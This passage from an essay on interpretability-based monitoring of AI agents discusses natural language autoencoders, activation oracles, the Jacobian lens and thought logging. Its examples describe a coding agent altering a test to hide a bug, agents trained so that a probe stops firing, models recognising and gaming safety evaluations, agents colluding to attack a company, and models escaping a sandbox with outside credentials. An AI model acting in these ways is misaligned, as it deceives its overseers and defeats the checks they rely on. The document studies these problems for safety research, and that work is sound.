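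The compute required is another limit. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and a long coding session can exceed that. Developers may not have to train a new NLA for every update, though, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for the original model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions.

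### What a good reconstruction proves

Pierucci and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. This is partly right, because if the reconstructor closely rebuilt the vector from the passages alone, the passages must have carried enough information to identify it.

However, the score weights each direction by how large the activation is along it. Suppose the activations have a mean of zero and one of them is $h = 3a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are directions of length one at right angles. A description that captures only $a$ accounts for $9/10$ of the squared length. If $a$ represents "Python code" and $b$ represents "this is a live customer database", the description could score 0.9 while omitting the more important fact.

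The information that does survive may also come with a false explanation, which is Šekrst and Geld's main point. Consider two descriptions of the coding agent's state just before the edit:

- "The agent is about to change an expected value from 31 to 30 because it wants to hide a bug."
- "The agent is about to change an expected value from 31 to 30 because the old value was out of date."

The reconstructor might be able to identify the activation from the first half of either sentence. Both sentences would then get almost the same score, although they have opposite implications for whether to stop the agent. If the wording after "because" does affect the rebuilt vector, training will favour whichever wording brings that vector closer to the original activation, whether or not the wording is true.

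Several checks limit this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so the two copies weren't relying on a private code in the wording. Deleting true claims lowered the scores more on average than deleting false ones. But false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness. All the claims were about the text, so the checks didn't test whether the NLA gives the right reason for the model's behaviour. The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training.

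In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, researchers replaced the summaries in the warm start with deliberately false ones. The resulting NLA scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, though under 1% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the normal NLA, the figure was only 7.6%. The NLA trained on false summaries may have scored well because those summaries still quoted the last word correctly, and the last word identifies much of the activation. Larger NLAs are much more accurate, but the experiment shows that the score can't be treated as a measure of truth.

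A rising reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which method the model had used for a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser has limited space, and training may replace a remark that helps an auditor with one that helps the reconstructor.

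A better test of a description is to edit it, use the edit to alter the model's activations, and see how the model's behaviour changes. In the rhyming example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that it mentioned a mouse instead of a rabbit. They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference, scaled to a suitable strength, to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, they asked the model for an odd number but revealed in the prompt that there was a reward for even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned neither odd answers nor any particular number.

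This is good evidence that the description identifies something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld point out that the change might work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so its effect doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. For the coding agent, researchers could change "hide a bug" to "update an old value" and see whether the agent now leaves the wrong test alone while still updating outdated tests. If both kinds of edit became more or less likely together, the two explanations would probably be different names for one internal pattern.

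### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several kinds of task, including answering questions about activations and predicting the surrounding text. More varied training helped the oracles with unfamiliar tasks. In one demonstration, the researchers had trained a model to play Taboo, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle reported both the model's aim and the word, "tree".

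Oracles are appealing for monitoring because people can ask them directly whether an agent expects anyone to check its edit. But an oracle can also use the question itself to guess an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in a question's wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, so a better oracle might make fewer such mistakes.

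*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that, in evaluations, a reader can use an activation to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from that text. Its answers could be as accurate as those of a reader that had found the model's own conclusion. Such a reader is like the human simulator, except that it works from a transcript instead of a video. The secret word in Taboo is a better test than a fact stated in the text because the model never writes the word, though its clues might let a reader guess it. A stricter test would keep the text identical and change only the activations, as concept injection does.

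Readers seem to do worst on the monitor's counterfactual field. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In their own experiment, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right answer marked and then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they used an NLA description to judge whether the mark had misled it. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't improve these judgements, nor did using extra layers or earlier positions. They suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals. That would make sense if such dispositions are mostly in the weights.

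### Patterns that are ready to become words

The Jacobian lens doesn't train a second model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They measure how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones, then average over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

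$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts that estimate into a ranking of words.

The averaging separates a general readiness to output a word from an effect in one context. Suppose a small push along some pattern raises the score of "fake" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three contexts. The average is 0.3, so the pattern generally prepares the model to output "fake". Another pattern might raise the score by 0.9 in the first context and lower it by 0.5 and 0.4 in the other two. Its average effect is zero, so "fake" wouldn't rank highly for it, despite its strong effect in the first context.

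Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word patterns. The lens has shown several words that an auditor would want to see. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, it showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise didn't show. For a model that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

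The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no entry for "change what the check compares against", although the researchers discuss extending it to phrases. The readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network and mostly show the next word in the final layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers blocked the J-space, but it lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

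### Described in words or organised by them

A description of an activation can be useful without matching the distinctions the network uses. For example, describing Italy as boot-shaped helps people find it on a map, even though boots had nothing to do with how the coastline formed.

The lens makes this problem easy to see, because there are more words in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation vector. Take a vector of only two numbers and three words with the patterns

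$$\text{test} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{hurry} = (0, 1), \qquad \text{cheat} = (0.7, 0.7)$$

The activation $(0.7, 0.7)$ can be written exactly as one unit of "cheat" or as 0.7 units of "test" plus 0.7 of "hurry". A researcher who prefers the description with fewer words would choose "cheat", but the network might compute "test" and "hurry" separately. Being able to write an activation as a combination of words is therefore no evidence that the network is organised by those words.

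The evidence that a word matches a model's internal structure is better when the model uses the corresponding pattern in several ways. Anthropic reports that once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. In this part of the network, some human words therefore seem to correspond to units that the model reasons with, rather than being labels that happen to fit one activation.

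Blocking the J-space suggests that it is a small part of the network, and that fluent speech, grammar and recall of simple facts don't depend on it. The coding agent might use the J-space to weigh up whether to repair the function. But if long training had made changing the expected value a habit, the edit might not involve the J-space, and the lens might show nothing about the reason. Neither the lens nor an NLA can establish that the rest of the network contains unnamed representations, since both can only return words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model might be unable to put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even when other methods can detect it.

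Fluent language can also conceal the mismatches that probes sometimes reveal. If the agent has one pattern for cheating and maintenance, a verbaliser may still describe it as "cheating" in one session and "maintenance" in another because of the surrounding code. Both descriptions might sound right to a reviewer. Researchers could test whether the distinction belongs to the agent or to the verbaliser by swapping that pattern between the sessions. If the descriptions changed but the agent's edits didn't, the distinction would have made no difference to the agent.

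### Training the model to fit the reader

Developers could train the model so that its internal state is easier to read, instead of improving the translator. One small, informal experiment used transformers that moved around a grid. Their input included only the nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to track their position over time. A linear probe found the exact position about 71% of the time in a model trained only to predict the next token, and about 95% of the time in models also trained to predict further ahead.

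A non-linear probe couldn't recover the missing information from the ordinary model, which suggests that the extra training improved what information the model represented, not just how that information was arranged. The gap was larger in models four times the size. Three ways of predicting ahead had similar effects.

This is encouraging for states that a monitor needs to track over a long session, such as whether the user has withdrawn permission to delete a file. But position was an easy case, because it has a correct value and representing it helps the network predict what comes next. Representing a hidden goal where a probe can find it does not help the network in this way.

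Training was also safe here because the probe played no part in it, so the models were not rewarded for changing the probe's output. Training directly against a monitor might not be safe. Suppose the coding agent's activations contain two copies of the fact that it is about to alter a test. A probe reads one copy, and the later layers use the other to make the edit. If developers penalise the agent whenever the probe raises an alarm, training can remove the copy that the probe reads while the agent still alters the test. Similarly, in the vault example, rewarding the AI according to a human simulator's answers would encourage it to fool the people watching the camera.

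Bazzani and Mossing saw a mild version of this in the reader itself. Rewarding an NLA for true claims and penalising it for false ones during a short final phase of training made its claims more accurate. Doing so throughout training made its descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Training a model on what it would report can sometimes also change its computation. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing the patterns for those words largely undid the improvement, so the training had changed something that affected the model's behaviour. This training taught the model to say something, whereas penalising a model for setting off alarms teaches it to avoid a reading, and there may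 be many more ways to do that.

Developers could tell the two outcomes apart by checking the agent's behaviour separately from the probe's output. Suppose that before training the agent alters the test in 40 of 100 sessions and the probe raises 38 alarms. If the probe raises only 3 alarms after training, the training has probably worked if the agent now alters the test in 4 sessions, but has only disabled the probe if the agent still alters it in 39. This comparison is easy because anyone can see whether a test file has changed. To check for a hidden goal that hasn't yet affected any edit, developers would need a second method of reading the agent's internal states that had played no part in the training, and the training might have disabled that one too.

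## Which parts of a model's cognitive state to monitor

Even if developers had a reader that could correctly answer any question about the coding agent's internal state, they would still have to decide which answers to include in the monitor's report. The fields for goal, self-model and counterfactual response are one choice among many, and recording everything might seem safer.

### Why a complete record is impossible

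Chalmers proposes something close to this, which he calls thought logging, as a long-term research aim. A thought-logging system would take a full description of an AI system's computation, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, adopts the goal of making that move, and then makes it.

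A log for the coding agent might look like this:

- Goal: the test passes.
- Judgement (95% confident): the test will pass if the expected value is 30.
- Goal: change 31 to 30.
- Action: change 31 to 30.

Chalmers would also like to log reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. These links could matter more than the entries themselves. If an agent made the edit because it mistakenly believed 30 was correct, its log might contain the same four entries.

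A log of everything an agent believes and is disposed to do would be endless. If the agent believes that the open file is a test, it arguably also believes that the file is a test or Paris is in Spain, and the same holds for any other statement after the "or". Even 20 such statements can be combined to give $2^{20}-1$ beliefs, which is more than a million. Nobody would want to read these, but the agent's more important dispositions are just as numerous, because it has some response to every possible error message, instruction and file.

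Chalmers suggests shortening the log by including only active states, only the most significant states on some scale, or only states that match a query.

A log of active states would leave out anything the agent never considers, such as the moon, but it would still be very long. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time, and suggests logging the active ones at every token. A session of 10,000 tokens would then produce a million entries. Most would be single concepts, which aren't enough to identify a plan. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, use probes to log whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy", in a tiny artificial world. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third detects which name goes with which country. The probes work only for the kinds of statement that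 the researchers chose in advance.

A log of activations would also miss information that an agent stores outside them. If the coding agent keeps the plan "loosen the tests that keep failing" in a notes file, its activations may contain no trace of the plan until it opens the file. Groups of agents can store far more in this way. In a 2026 incident described by Pierucci and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A log of one agent's activations would have contained little of what the group had worked out. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend studying both the messages between agents and the internal states that those messages produce.

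A short record could still be complete in a weaker sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls a description of a network causally complete if it fully determines the network's output. Let $z$ be the internal state, $f(z)$ the output and $g(z)$ the description. The description is causally complete if some function $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\varphi(g(z)) = f(z)$$

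for every $z$. Such a record could leave out everything that makes no difference to the output. The monitor's three fields clearly fail this test, since two sessions with identical entries can contain quite different code. The paper considers causal completeness possible for networks trained on artificial tasks, such as modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks), but unlikely for ChatGPT. A monitor could aim lower, at a description that determines whether the next action is harmful but not how the agent words its comments.

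### Four criteria for what to include

People must decide what counts as significant before they can rank a model's states, or what to look for before they can search them. They could choose a state by whether it is relevant to a specified harm, how strongly it influences the model's actions, whether the model can report it in words, or how much it differs from normal activity.

Developers can choose which states to monitor by listing the harms they want to prevent, such as stolen passwords or sabotaged tests, and working backwards to the states that would make each one more likely. The monitor can then include a state that hasn't affected anything yet, such as knowledge of where a company keeps its passwords. This method misses harms that nobody listed, and it may miss ordinary causes of the listed ones. For example, if an agent ruins a test because it has a general habit of changing whatever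 a check compares against, a monitor for intent to sabotage may detect nothing.

That habit would qualify if developers chose what to monitor by causal influence, because it affects what the agent does. But almost every state affects some word of the output, so they would have to restrict the criterion to consequential actions, such as which file the agent edits. They would also miss knowledge that the agent isn't using yet and some good warning signs. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares how well probes read a property with what happens when researchers steer a model along the same direction. From the 1,000th step of training onwards, the probes would correctly rank an example with the property against one without it at least 99% of the time. Steering had no effect in 43 of 48 cases and a significant harmful effect in four others, all early in training. A probe can still be useful without causal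 influence, just as a barometer can warn of a storm even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Causal influence is therefore too strict a requirement for a monitor that only raises alarms, but it is a sensible one for a system that responds to an alarm by altering activations.

If we chose what to monitor by verbal report, we would include what the model writes in its reasoning, what it says when asked, and what a tool such as a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes in its activations. People can understand these reports without special training, but some of the explanations are false, and the reports leave out habits that the model never puts into words. The sources can also disagree. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model refused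 to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test, but NLA descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

The words a model uses may change their meaning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, found that reasoning models used words such as "watchers" and "marinade" far more often than expected, often in several senses that were hard to interpret. So even an accurate written report from a model may use human words for distinctions that differ somewhat from human ones.

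The last criterion needs no words at all. Developers record the activations from many ordinary sessions and measure how far a new state lies from them. If feature $i$ normally has an average of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, a simple score is

$$d^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Suppose one feature normally averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Readings of 12 and 1.5 are 1 and 5 standard deviations above average, so the score is $1^2 + 5^2 = 26$. Almost all of it comes from the second feature, which changed by a smaller amount but normally varies very little. This score can detect an internal state that has no human name, but it can't detect harmful behaviour that is already common in ordinary sessions, and it may raise an alarm when the agent first works in an unfamiliar programming language.

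The choice of criterion would change the monitor's report on the coding agent considerably:

| Criterion | Goal | Self-model | Counterfactual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a named harm | Stays if test tampering is on the list | Keeps the agent's permissions, drops "assistant" | Stays, as a question about whether the agent would bypass a restriction |
| Causal influence on action | Stays if changing the pattern changes the edit | Keeps only the parts that affect the edit | Goes, unless the agent has formed a fallback plan |
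| Availability to verbal report | Becomes the goal the agent can state | Becomes the agent's description of itself, true or false | Becomes the agent's own prediction |
| Departure from normal activity | No entry, only a score for the whole state | No entry | No entry |

### Why better readers aren't enough

An invented calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions. Of these, 80 pass through internal states that fit the monitor's named categories, and the readers catch 90% of those. The monitor then catches

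$$100 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$$

actions and misses 28. Perfect readers would catch eight more, but the monitor would still miss 20 however good the readers became.

Developers might not notice these 20, because the 72 actions they caught all fit a named category. If they reviewed only those, the categories would seem complete. To find the gap, they need harmful actions discovered in some other way. For example, if customer complaints revealed a random 50 of the 100 actions, the monitor would have missed about 14 of them, roughly four because the readers failed and ten because the actions fit no category.

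The calculation also has to include false alarms, because harmful actions are probably rare. Suppose the 100 harmful actions occur among a million actions, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People would then have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find 72 harmful actions, or about 140 alarms for each harmful action found. At five minutes per review, this would take about 840 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 15 would be real.

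Every new category adds false alarms. Suppose developers find a category that covers half of the remaining 20 harmful actions, with readers as accurate as the others. Monitoring it would catch nine more harmful actions and add about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in 112 of the new alarms would be real. The category might still be worth monitoring if the harm is the loss of a customer database, but not if it is a bad test.

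A slower second check can improve these numbers. Suppose reruns under changed conditions confirm 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. Then 68 real alarms and 20 false ones would remain of the 1,072 from the original categories. Many false alarms in the first stage are therefore acceptable, provided the second stage is accurate and doesn't make the same mistakes.

### What to do about the actions outside the categories

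Developers could keep using human categories despite the gap between them and a model's internal structure. Companies and governments write rules about theft, deception and sabotage, and Pierucci and colleagues consider familiar categories indispensable for evaluation and governance. A rule to stop the agent whenever activation along direction 31,402 exceeds 0.7 would mean nothing to most of the people it affected, and developers would have to replace it for every new model.

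However, a word can describe an action well without describing what caused it. In Pierucci and colleagues' account, the agent's situation produces an internal variable, $\xi$, which then produces the action. People might be right to call the action sabotage even if $\xi$ tracks some mixture of oversight, available tools and how close the task is to completion. People who favour human categories can reply that rules need human terms only for outcomes. "Don't alter a test to hide a bug" is a clear rule, and developers could enforce it with any internal signal that predicts a violation. This reply seems right, but it allows some of the monitor's own categories to be unfamiliar.

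Pierucci and colleagues would add a search for what the named categories miss. They call the problem construct completeness, meaning whether a list of categories includes every property that the model represents and that matters for its behaviour. Their search starts from stable, causally active structures inside the model, and they suggest a statistical test for candidates. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that changing a structure has only the effects of context and general disruption, and let $H_1$ add an effect specific to that structure. The test computes a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are under $H_1$ than under $H_0$.

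In a simplified example, the coding agent skips its checks in 30% of sessions when researchers add random directions. $H_0$ therefore predicts a rate of 30% for the candidate direction, while $H_1$ predicts 70%. If the agent skips its checks in 14 of 20 sessions with the candidate direction, the Bayes factor is $(0.7/0.3)^{14} \times (0.3/0.7)^{6} \approx 880$, which strongly supports a specific effect. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to specify both hypotheses before they evaluate the evidence, so that they can't adjust $H_1$ to fit the results.

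Developers cannot prove that a search has found everything, but they can judge each addition by checking whether, in new sessions, it predicts harmful actions that the existing fields failed to predict. They would have a reason to keep looking if the model altered tests at clearly different rates in groups of sessions with identical entries in every field. People may not know how to respond to an alarm about an unnamed direction, but if that direction usually precedes skipped checks, they could run those checks.

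A third approach is to look for anomalies instead of individual structures. The monitor would compare each state with normal activity and alert people when the difference is large, so it could catch some harmful actions that nobody had anticipated. The main difficulty is false alarms. If the monitor caught half of the 20 missed actions and flagged 1% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The reviewer would also get no hint from the alarm about what was wrong.

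Developers could reduce this problem by using the detector to decide where to look rather than to stop the agent. For example, they could examine the 100 most unusual states each day with slower tools. Behaviour that training has made routine, such as altering tests, is harder to detect. Developers could exclude sessions with altered tests from the record of normal activity, but only because they already have a category for them.

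Friedman and Duede would put behaviour across varied contexts first. They draw on Krakauer and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that neuroscience had focused too much on the parts of the brain. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never learn that birds fly. Research on weakly electric fish shows how studying behaviour can lead to a mechanism. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

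Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and conversation history. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as a ban on single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated beliefs and their choices had shifted significantly. Developers could use this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs, for instance by checking an agent more often after a long argument with a user.

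They also call for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. One session in which the coding agent repairs a function is a weak test of the claim that it avoids cheating, because a careless agent might have done the same. A more severe test would make the repair difficult and the test file easy to edit, and give the agent no sign that anyone will look.

The last of these conditions is becoming hard to meet. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2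 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The Decoder reports that in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took covert actions more often when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning.

Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They see slow, limited conclusions as an advantage, given what is at stake. They don't reject research on internal mechanisms. Such research could help them decide which of their tests are severe, because a pass is informative only when there is evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. Tests before release also can't replace a monitor that has to stop an agent before it deletes a database.

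### What developers examined in late 2026

Developers' main safety documents still start from named harms. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, misalignment, cyberattacks, harmful requests, bias and users' wellbeing. It also covers the model's safety as an agent, including how well it resists malicious instructions in material it reads. Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Most of these categories concern what a model can do or how it behaves, so developers can test them without identifying an internal state.

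Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in certain contexts is low. It lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that misalignment in certain contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Its safeguards for internal use include automated monitoring after the event, classifiers that can block actions, restricted environments and reviews of code changes.

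Evidence from inside the models has a supporting role in these assessments. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs and checked the results with other methods. Although NLAs can return any description, one of their main findings fell under a familiar category, evaluation awareness. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic combined interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, according to Help Net Security.

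Internal monitoring became a higher priority towards the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret. By December, the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Its current aims include monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

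Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a monitor that relies on written reasoning will miss more of what leads to an action.

Monitoring for unspoken misalignment resembles querying Chalmers's thought log. It searches a model's activations as well as its words, but people still decide in advance what counts as misalignment. If an agent habitually changed whatever a check compares results against, they might not count this as misalignment until it had ruined a test that somebody needed.
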